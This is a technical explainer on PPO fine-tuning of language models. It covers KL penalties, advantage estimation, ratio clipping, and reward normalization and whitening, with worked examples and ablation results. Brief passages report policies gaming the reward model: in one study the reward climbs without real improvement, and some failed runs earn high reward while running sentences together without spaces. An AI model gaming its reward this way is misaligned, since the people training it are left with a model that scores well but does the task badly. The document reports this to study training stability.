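# Reward normalization, whitening and clipping in PPO fine-tuning of language models

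## How PPO turns a score into a change in the model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, a procedure that lets a model act, rates what it did, and makes the better-rated actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became a standard way to fine-tune language models on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, an action is the choice of one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the rating comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

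Turning that rating into a change in the language model's weights takes a good deal of arithmetic. Normalization shifts and rescales the rating so that its average and spread take convenient values. Whitening divides other quantities by their spread within the current batch, and clipping cuts off values or gradients beyond some limit. These operations are hard to understand without the calculation they modify, so that calculation comes first.

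### Four models and one loop

PPO fine-tuning needs four models, each usually a large language model. The policy is the model being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, which was produced by supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The SFT model stays frozen and serves as the reference for measuring how far the policy has drifted. The reward model takes a prompt with a finished response and returns one number, the score. The value function, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come at each position in the same text. Only the policy and the value function change during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the need to coordinate all four models as one reason the method is hard to train and scale.

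One property of the reward model matters for everything that follows. It learns from pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that a human labeler chose and a response $y_r$ that the labeler rejected. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

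Training runs in cycles. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the responses along with the probability of each token and the value function's prediction at each position. The reward model scores the responses. The program then makes several passes, called epochs, over the stored batch. In each epoch, it shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches, and takes one gradient step per minibatch, changing the weights slightly in the direction that improves the objective. After the last epoch, the program discards the batch, and the updated policy samples a new one.

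Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) illustrates the loop with a batch of eight items, two minibatches and four epochs, so the model takes eight gradient steps before generating new text. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, used batches of 512 responses, a single minibatch and four epochs. Their runs of a million responses therefore come to about 1,950 batches and 7,800 gradient steps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, though the DAPO method takes 16. Tülu 3's developers used four steps for the open model's 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions but only one for the 405-billion version, to keep training stable.

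PPO was designed to allow this reuse of data. Standard policy-gradient methods made one update per sample, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy enough to damage it. Much of the machinery described below is meant to prevent this.

### From one score to a reward for every token

To the algorithm, a response is a chain of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Every action needs a reward, but the reward model gives only one number for the whole response. The usual solution is to put the score on the last token, and to subtract at every token, the last one included, a charge for moving away from the SFT model:

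$$r_t = -\beta \,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases}\text{score} & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that sampled the response, $T$ is the position of the last token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model is the log-ratio in this formula, summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses sampled from the policy. The sum of a response's token rewards therefore estimates the RLHF objective given by Huang and colleagues, which is the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. In one completion that they logged, the score of 4.50 appears at the end-of-sequence token, and the reward at every other position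 is only the KL penalty.

The KL divergence is never negative, but the log-ratio of a single token can be. If the policy gives a token less probability than the SFT model does, the penalty for that token becomes a small bonus.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of answering and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second function matters less where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, and Lambert notes that many people who train reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

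It is easy to get the sign or form of this term wrong. In a small example from a Hugging Face post, the new log-probabilities of three tokens differ from the original model's by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, and the score is 0.4. The post adds $\beta$ times these differences to the rewards, when it should subtract them. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the starting value in the code that Hugging Face reproduced, the correct rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The formula as printed would make the third reward 0.495, which would reward the policy for drifting from the original model. A blog post, *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023), has the minus sign but prints a quotient of two logarithms instead of the logarithm of a quotient. Taken literally, that formula would subtract $\beta$ from the reward at every token even if the policy had not changed.

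### From rewards to advantages

The return from token $t$ is the sum of the token rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For language models, $\gamma$ is almost always 1. Lambert's reason is that the score applies to the whole response, so discounting would arbitrarily shrink the credit given to early tokens.

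The simplest policy-gradient method would move the weights along $G_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each token $a_t$, where $G_t$ is the token's return and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the token more probable. This works on average, but the updates are noisy. If every response to an easy prompt scores around 5, every token gets a strong push upward, and the useful information (one response scored 5.2, another 4.9) is a small difference between large pushes.

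Subtracting a baseline removes most of this noise, and it does so without biasing the average, provided that the baseline depends only on the state and not on the token chosen there. The proof takes one line. For a baseline $b(s)$, the expected extra term is

$$b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The natural baseline is the expected return from that state, which the value function $V(s_t)$ estimates. The return minus this prediction is one estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a token turned out than the value function predicted.

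It is not the only possible estimate. One could also wait for a single reward and then trust the value function for the rest, which gives the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V$ equal to 0 after the last token. Or one could wait for two rewards, or ten. A short wait gives little noise, but the estimate inherits whatever is wrong with the value function. A long wait relies on what really happened and inherits the luck of the sampling. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all these waiting times and gives the estimate that uses $k$ real rewards a weight proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The weighted average collapses into a short sum,

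$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

which a program computes from the end of the response backward as $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the single temporal-difference error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and what is left is the return minus $V(s_t)$. Huang and colleagues use 0.95, which Lambert calls a common default.

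### A response of four tokens

This example uses a four-token response with a score of 0.8, and sets $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The value predictions and the log-ratios to the SFT model are inputs, and the remaining rows follow from the formulas.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-ratio to the SFT model | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
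| Token reward | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.015 | 0.795 |
| Return | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| Value prediction | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.195 |
| Advantage (GAE) | 0.434 | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.195 |

The last token's reward is 0.8 minus 0.05 × 0.1. Token 2 was less probable under the policy than under the SFT model, so it receives a bonus of 0.005. The four penalties total 0.025, about 3% of the score.

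We calculate the advantages from the last token to the first. Token 4's advantage is its own error, 0.795 − 0.6 = 0.195. For each earlier token, we add 0.95 times the next token's advantage to the token's own error. This gives 0.085 + 0.95 × 0.195 = 0.270 for token 3, 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.270 = 0.362 for token 2, and 0.090 + 0.95 × 0.362 = 0.434 for token 1. All four are positive because the value function predicted less than the response earned, so this response as a whole becomes more probable. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages would equal the errors in the fifth row. With $\lambda = 1$, they would be 0.475, 0.385, 0.280 and 0.195 for tokens 1 to 4.

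$\lambda$ has little effect over four tokens but a larger one in longer text. The error at the last token, where the score arrives, has a weight of $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ at token 1 in this example. In a summary of 53 tokens, the length that Huang and colleagues sampled, its weight at the first token is $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07. The score therefore affects the early tokens' advantages almost entirely through the value function's predictions.

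### From advantages to a gradient step

At this point every token has an advantage, and the program can start its passes over the batch. On the first gradient step the policy is still the one that sampled the text. On later steps it is not, and the stored tokens are no longer quite what the policy would now write. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

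the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The comparison with the SFT model inside the KL penalty is a different quantity. Token 1 in the example was $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as probable under the sampling policy as under the SFT model, yet its ratio at the first gradient step is exactly 1. The SFT model stays the same for the whole of training, while $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every new batch.

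For the ratio to start at exactly 1, the model must also give the same probabilities both times it processes the same text. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, prevents this, so Huang and colleagues turn it off.

The policy then maximizes the average over tokens of the clipped objective from the original PPO paper:

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

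The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a few steps have raised the ratio for token 1 to 1.25, the unclipped term is 1.25 × 0.434 = 0.542 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.434 = 0.520. The minimum is the clipped term, which no longer depends on the ratio, so the token's gradient is zero. If updates for other tokens had instead lowered the ratio to 0.75, the two terms would be 0.325 and 0.347. The minimum would then be the unclipped term, and its gradient would still push the ratio back up. For negative advantages, the gradient is zero when the ratio is below 0.8 but remains when it is above 1.2. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when the ratio has already left the range in the direction that increases the objective.

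Clipping the ratio does not strictly limit how far the policy can move. Even when clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, the token's probability can still change, because gradients from other tokens update the weights they all share.

The value function trains on the same minibatches, by reducing the squared error

$$\tfrac12\big(V(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2.$$

The target $\hat R_t$ varies between implementations. Zheng and colleagues describe using the observed return. With GAE, Lambert's code uses the advantage plus the old prediction, which gives targets of 0.734, 0.762, 0.770 and 0.795 for the four tokens. The observed returns are 0.775, 0.785, 0.780 and 0.795. With either target, the predictions in the example should rise, and a second response of the same quality would then earn smaller advantages. The program multiplies the value loss by a coefficient, 0.1 in the replication by Huang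 and colleagues, and adds it to the negative of the policy objective.

### Where the numbers change on the way

The calculation above used every number raw. Real code intervenes at five points, in this order:

1. The score. Normalization multiplies it by a gain and adds a bias, with both estimated beforehand or from running statistics. Some code clips the result. If a response never reached an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, many programs overwrite its score with a fixed low number.
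2. The token rewards. Once the KL penalties are in, reward whitening may divide all token rewards by their standard deviation in the current batch, while keeping their mean.
3. The advantages. After GAE, advantage whitening shifts and scales them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. The ratio. The objective clips it to the range around 1, separately for each token and at each gradient step.
5. The value loss. Many implementations also limit how far a prediction may move from the one stored at sampling time before its gradient is cut off.

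Responses differ in length, so the program fills the shorter ones with padding, and a padding mask marks which positions hold real tokens. The program has to apply this mask to the token rewards, to every mean and standard deviation taken over tokens, and to the final averages of both losses. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* lists wrong masking among the implementation mistakes that raise no error message and are harder to find than errors in the mathematics.

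The order matters because the KL penalty is combined with the score between the first point and the second. Halving the score in the example to 0.4 makes the penalties of 0.025 about 6% of the score instead of about 3%, so the policy has more reason to stay near the SFT model. Halving the token rewards instead shrinks the score and the penalty by the same proportion, so the trade-off between them stays the same and only the overall size of the signal changes.

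Sources use the term "whitening" differently. Lambert describes it as giving rewards or advantages a mean of zero and a variance of one. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code does this to the advantages but adds the mean back for the rewards. That code also computes the statistics for both from each minibatch, so the same response can get different values depending on which other responses are shuffled into its minibatch. Hugging Face's reproduction uses a single minibatch per batch, so this variation disappears and whitening only has to be calculated once.

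Group-based methods, the best known of which is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), don't use a value function. They sample several responses to the same prompt, subtract the group's mean score from each score, usually divide by the group's standard deviation, and use the result as the advantage for every token in the response. GRPO keeps the ratio and its clipping, but it normally adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the token rewards.

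## Where the settings came from and which studies tested them

Several of PPO's standard settings come from experiments on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues compared clip ranges on seven such tasks, chosen because they needed little computation, with three random seeds per task. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, a clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a range of 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

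OpenAI also released PPO in Baselines, its public repository of reference code, with operations that the paper barely described or left out. The code limited how far the value function's predictions could move, divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and clipped rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Anyone who reused the code also got these operations.

### From robots to text

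In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing book passages with positive sentiment, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. They trained the policy with PPO2, the version of PPO in Baselines, and report keeping its default values for every parameter they did not list. The listed values include a discount factor of 1, four epochs per batch with one minibatch each, and batches of 1,024 responses for the continuation tasks and 512 for the summaries. They also normalized the reward model's scores and added a KL penalty against the language model they started from.

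Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

If the policy's KL divergence exceeds its target, $\beta$ rises by at most 2% per update. The code sets this target to 6 for the style tasks.

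When the reward model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. So the inherited defaults worked on text, though other values might have worked better.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adapted the method to summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They started the policy from a supervised fine-tuned model, gave the value function its own network, and fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 for their main runs. They chose the PPO learning rates from only a few trials and a rough extrapolation from model size. Human labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

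Huang and colleagues replicated this work in 2024, using the same PPO setup except for the learning rate. The table compares their settings with two sets from the original PPO paper.

| Setting | Simulated robots, 2017 | Atari games, 2017 | TL;DR replication, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip range for the ratio | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 | 0.2 |
| Clip range for value predictions | same as for the ratio (Baselines code only) | same as for the ratio (Baselines code only) | 0.2 |
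| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $\beta$ (KL penalty against the SFT model) | none | none | 0.05 |
| Value coefficient | irrelevant, because the networks are separate | 1 | 0.1 |
| Epochs per batch | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Minibatches per epoch | 32 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 | 12 | 4 |

The clip range of 0.2 and the $\lambda$ of 0.95 are the same for robots and for summaries, but the number of gradient steps per batch has fallen from 320 to four. The clip range applies to the ratio's total movement over all the steps on one batch, so the policy has many more chances to leave the range in 320 steps than in four. A range of 0.2 may therefore be a tight limit in one setting and a loose one in the other, depending on the learning rate.

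### What the extra code was worth

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) first showed how much the undocumented operations mattered by comparing PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO also increases the ratio-weighted advantage, but it limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which takes more computation. PPO replaced that limit with clipping, which researchers generally credited for PPO's better results.

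Engstrom and colleagues found nine operations in the Baselines version of PPO that were missing from the TRPO code. They were value clipping, reward scaling, reward clipping, observation normalization, observation clipping, a special initialization of the network weights, a learning rate that falls during training, a particular activation function, and a cap on the size of the whole gradient.

Limited computing power restricted the full comparison in "Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" to four PPO implementation choices: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and learning rate decay. The study trained simulated walkers and humanoids with each of the 16 combinations, using five random seeds and keeping the best of several learning rates. Reward scaling, initialization and learning rate decay each changed the results substantially, and the highest rewards required all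 three.

The main experiment then tested each of the two algorithms with and without the extra operations. Each number below is the average reward over at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

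In the usual comparison, between the first row and the last, PPO beats TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points, but this changes both the algorithm and the extras. When neither algorithm has the extras, PPO leads by only 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and trails by 56 on Walker2d. Most of the improvement previously attributed to ratio clipping came from the surrounding code. PPO with tuned extras and no ratio clipping often matched standard PPO.

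Engstrom and colleagues go further and conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are held fixed, but their results don't quite support this. With the extras, TRPO beats PPO by 224 points on Humanoid, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. The comparison is uneven, though, because they searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO used the standard Baselines set.

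The extras also affected the KL divergence between successive policies. On Humanoid, it tended to keep rising when PPO ran without them, but with them it peaked about halfway through training and then fell.

Only some of these settings apply to language models. Normalizing and clipping observations makes sense for a robot's sensor readings but has no obvious counterpart for tokens. Initialization and the activation function matter for small networks trained from scratch, but a language model's architecture is fixed and its weights are pretrained before PPO starts. The operations on rewards, values, gradients and the learning rate do have counterparts, so language-model studies could retest those.

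Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger test. They built more than 50 choices into a single program, checked that it reproduced PPO's published performance, and then trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. They designed the study to account for interactions between choices, which affect every study of this kind. For example, the best learning rate depends on the minibatch size, so changing one choice while holding the rest fixed can give a misleading answer. Changing everything at random doesn't work either, because almost all of the resulting agents fail to learn.

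As a compromise, Andrychowicz and colleagues sorted the choices into eight groups in which they expected interactions. They drew random combinations within one group at a time and kept everything else close to the Baselines defaults. They then judged each option by the 95th percentile of performance among the runs that used it. This is roughly the best result a researcher could expect from trying that option with about 20 random settings of the other choices in its group. An option therefore isn't penalized for doing badly in combinations that a researcher would discard.

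*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), by Shengyi Huang and four co-authors, is a tutorial that reproduces PPO's published results and catalogs what the code does. It includes no new ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). Of the 37 details, 13 are general, nine apply to Atari games, nine to continuous control such as robot movement, five to networks with memory, and one to a special type of action. The post also notes that OpenAI had refactored the Baselines code several times, which could change its results. "The Baselines default" therefore depends on the version, and researchers replicating it have to state which one they copied.

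### Three studies on language models

In the 2023 Hugging Face post, Huang and colleagues turned to language models and tried to match OpenAI's 2019 code as exactly as possible. They ran the original program, which required a specific cloud machine with eight GPUs, and replaced datasets that had become partly corrupted or lost. Their own version produced learning curves nearly identical to the original's on the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks.

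They also saved the original program's prompts, responses and rewards to compare the two versions' internal statistics over the first two epochs. This let them trace a discrepancy to the Adam optimizer, which PyTorch and TensorFlow implement differently. Such matching is strong evidence of what the 2019 code did, but it doesn't show which operations helped. The post also leaves out summarization, for which a single run took almost four days. The reward went up, but the outputs looked overfitted and did not show the sentence-copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

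In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to write summaries. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and ran four random seeds for each size. Every stage of training used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, whereas OpenAI had tuned the stages separately. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

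Two of the runs at the smallest size failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and they earned more reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The larger models used the same settings, so the problem may have been the reward model. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

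Summary length may also explain part of the 80% figure, because PPO made summaries longer and GPT-3.5's preference for the PPO summaries grew with their length. But the PPO models still beat the SFT models among summaries of similar relative length. Huang and colleagues list over 20 details, mostly to document what the code does. Reward whitening is the only PPO operation on the list that they switched on and off to compare final win rates.

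Zheng and colleagues ran the most ablations. Using 7-billion-parameter chat models and mostly a random subset of their Chinese data, they compared ways to scale and clip rewards and advantages, keep the policy near its starting point, and initialize the policy and value function. They trained these models only long enough to compare the methods, not to reach their best performance.

Zheng and colleagues found that in a plain PPO run, the reward kept climbing while humans and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the responses. They therefore judged training by other measures instead of the reward: the KL divergence from the SFT model, response length, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about its own text. Collapsing runs showed long responses with low perplexity. These measures are useful for spotting instability, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a stable run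 is not necessarily a good one.

"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" compared PPO settings and combined several into a recipe called PPO-max. The recipe normalizes and clips rewards using their historical mean and spread, adds the KL penalty, and trains the value function before the policy starts to change. It also clips the value loss, caps the gradient, limits the reuse of old data, and mixes in ordinary language-model training to preserve general abilities. Training with this recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

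On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5%. On helpfulness prompts the figures were 44% and 30%. These results show that PPO-max as a whole improves on supervised fine-tuning, but not how much each component contributed, because the annotators did not compare PPO-max with plain PPO. Most of the earlier tests changed one operation at a time, so the warning from Andrychowicz and colleagues about interactions applies to them.

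At least one result from robotics did not carry over. Reward scaling made little difference in these runs, although it had greatly affected the results of Engstrom and colleagues.

### What is still in use in 2026

The clipped ratio is the most durable of the inherited settings, since group-based methods such as GRPO kept it. These methods do not need value clipping, critic initialization, or $\lambda$ in its usual role.

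The older advice largely stands for people who still train with PPO itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends normalizing advantages over the whole batch of sampled data and tracking the KL divergence to catch destructive updates that clipping fails to prevent.

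## Normalizing the reward model's score with a fixed gain and bias

PPO receives the score on whatever scale the reward model's training produced. The simplest correction is to multiply the score by a gain and add a bias, both of which stay fixed while the policy trains.

### Why the raw scale is arbitrary

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any function of the prompt can be added to the score without changing a comparison, because both responses share the prompt and the addition cancels. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax law therefore doesn't show that the poem was better. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt wouldn't determine the zero point, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in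 *Reward Bias Substitution*.

The reward model's loss depends on the spread of its scores. A gap of 1 between two scores means the model gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Doubling all the scores would keep every ranking but make the predictions more confident. The spread therefore depends on how confidently a reward model separates its training pairs, which varies with its size, data and random seed.

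Huang and colleagues measured this on validation data in their replication of the TL;DR work. The ± figures give the variation between four seeds.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy on validation pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 62.8% |
| 2.8B | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 66.9% |
| 6.9B | 4.783 ± 1.545 | 1.912 ± 0.078 | 68.9% |

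For the 2.8B model, changing the seed typically moved the mean score by more than the scores' standard deviation. The spread doesn't track accuracy either, since the 1B model is the least accurate but has a wider spread than the 2.8B model.

### Deriving the gain and bias

Suppose the scores on some sample of responses have mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and we want them to have mean $\mu_T$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The new score is $g\,r + b$, which has mean $g\mu_D + b$ and standard deviation $g\sigma_D$ for a positive gain $g$. Setting these equal to the targets gives

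$$g = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = \mu_T - g\,\mu_D.$$

Ziegler and colleagues chose a target mean of 0 and a target standard deviation of 1. With the 6.9B figures above, the gain would be 1/1.912 = 0.523 and the bias −0.523 × 4.783 = −2.50. A raw score of 8 would become 1.68, meaning the response scores 1.68 standard deviations above average.

The gain and bias depend on the sample of completions as well as the formula. Huang and colleagues traced how OpenAI's 2019 code computes them. The code first sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0 to remove any earlier normalization. It then draws prompts from the task's dataset, has the original pretrained language model complete them rather than the policy being trained, scores the completions, and computes the gain and bias from the scores. It does this once before training the reward model and again afterward.

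PPO starts from the original model, so the first batches have scores with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Later batches should average above 0, because training is meant to raise the score. The fixed scale also gives meaning to other constants in the code. For example, a continuation without a period in the right place gets a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the original model's average.

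Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training. This mattered most when they collected human labels during PPO, because they retrained the reward model 19 times after the policy had started to learn, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the reward's zero point and spread mid-run.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still uses this method. It runs the initial language model over all training prompts, measures the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and normalizes with those values during training. The aim was to make rewards comparable between reward models, so that the experiment could show which ones the policy would exploit.

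### Shifting the score without rescaling it

Stiennon and colleagues dropped the gain and, after training their reward model, only shifted its scores so that those of the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In their replication of this work, Huang and colleagues scored every reference summary in the supervised dataset and used the mean score to set the bias of the reward model's final layer.

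A score of 0 now means "as good as the average human summary" instead of "as good as the original model's average output". This zero point is still only an average over prompts. For one Reddit post about a relationship, the 6.9B reward model gave the human summary −1.66, the 1B SFT model's summary −3.42 and the 1B PPO model's summary 2.87. The PPO summary's 4.53-point lead over the human one is more informative than its distance from 0.

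Reward models can also be trained to center their scores. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the TRL library has an optional term in the reward model's loss that penalizes mean scores that differ from 0. This removes the need to measure the mean separately, but it doesn't adjust the spread of the scores.

### What a shift and a change of scale do to the policy

The effect of either operation follows from the best possible solution to the RLHF objective. With $r$ for the score, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

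$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_0\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

for any two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ to a prompt $x$. Only the difference between the scores appears. A constant added to every complete response therefore cancels, even if it depends on the prompt, and the preferred policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues checked this with PPO: subtracting a reference score for each prompt, without any other change, did not alter the results.

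The shift has to apply to every response. If the code gives unfinished responses a fixed score of −1, raising all the other scores by 3 makes finishing worth 3 points more. The value function also has to learn the new level of the returns.

A gain doesn't cancel. Multiplying the score by $g$ gives

$$g\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL} = g\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{g}\,\text{KL}\right),$$

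so the policy faces the same trade-off as with the raw score and a coefficient of $\beta/g$. Dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$ is a gain of $1/\sigma$, which makes the effective coefficient $\beta\sigma$.

The TL;DR replication used $\beta = 0.05$ on scores that it had shifted but not rescaled. Dividing the scores by the reward model's standard deviation would have acted like raising $\beta$ to 0.05 × 1.912 = 0.096 for the 6.9B model and 0.05 × 1.361 = 0.068 for the 2.8B model. If two summaries are equally likely under the SFT model and their raw scores differ by 0.1, the optimal policy for the raw score makes the higher-scoring one $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. After the division, this factor falls to 2.8 for the 6.9B model and 4.3 for the 2.8B model.

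Leaving out the gain also makes the strength of the KL penalty depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. A $\beta$ of 0.05 equals 0.026 standard deviations of the score per unit of KL divergence for the 6.9B model and 0.037 for the 2.8B model, so the penalty is about 40% stricter for the 2.8B model. An experiment that compares reward models at the same $\beta$ therefore also varies the penalty, unless it normalizes the scores.

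It isn't obvious which scale is right. If a reward model's probabilities are accurate, a narrow spread of scores means that it can't distinguish the responses well, and the policy should then stay closer to the SFT model. Raw scores have this effect automatically, while dividing by the standard deviation removes it. But this argument holds only if the reward model is well calibrated, and Huang and colleagues found that theirs were not. Larger score gaps went with higher accuracy, but the accuracy didn't match the predicted probabilities.

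Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies under PPO with a KL penalty, as Lamparth and colleagues note. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the common argument that a reward model only needs to be right up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the ranking. That is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for this kind of training.

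### Running statistics and clipping

PPO-max, the recipe of Zheng and colleagues, replaces the fixed measurement with a running one and then clips the result:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores recorded so far in training, and $\delta$ is the largest absolute value allowed for a normalized score.

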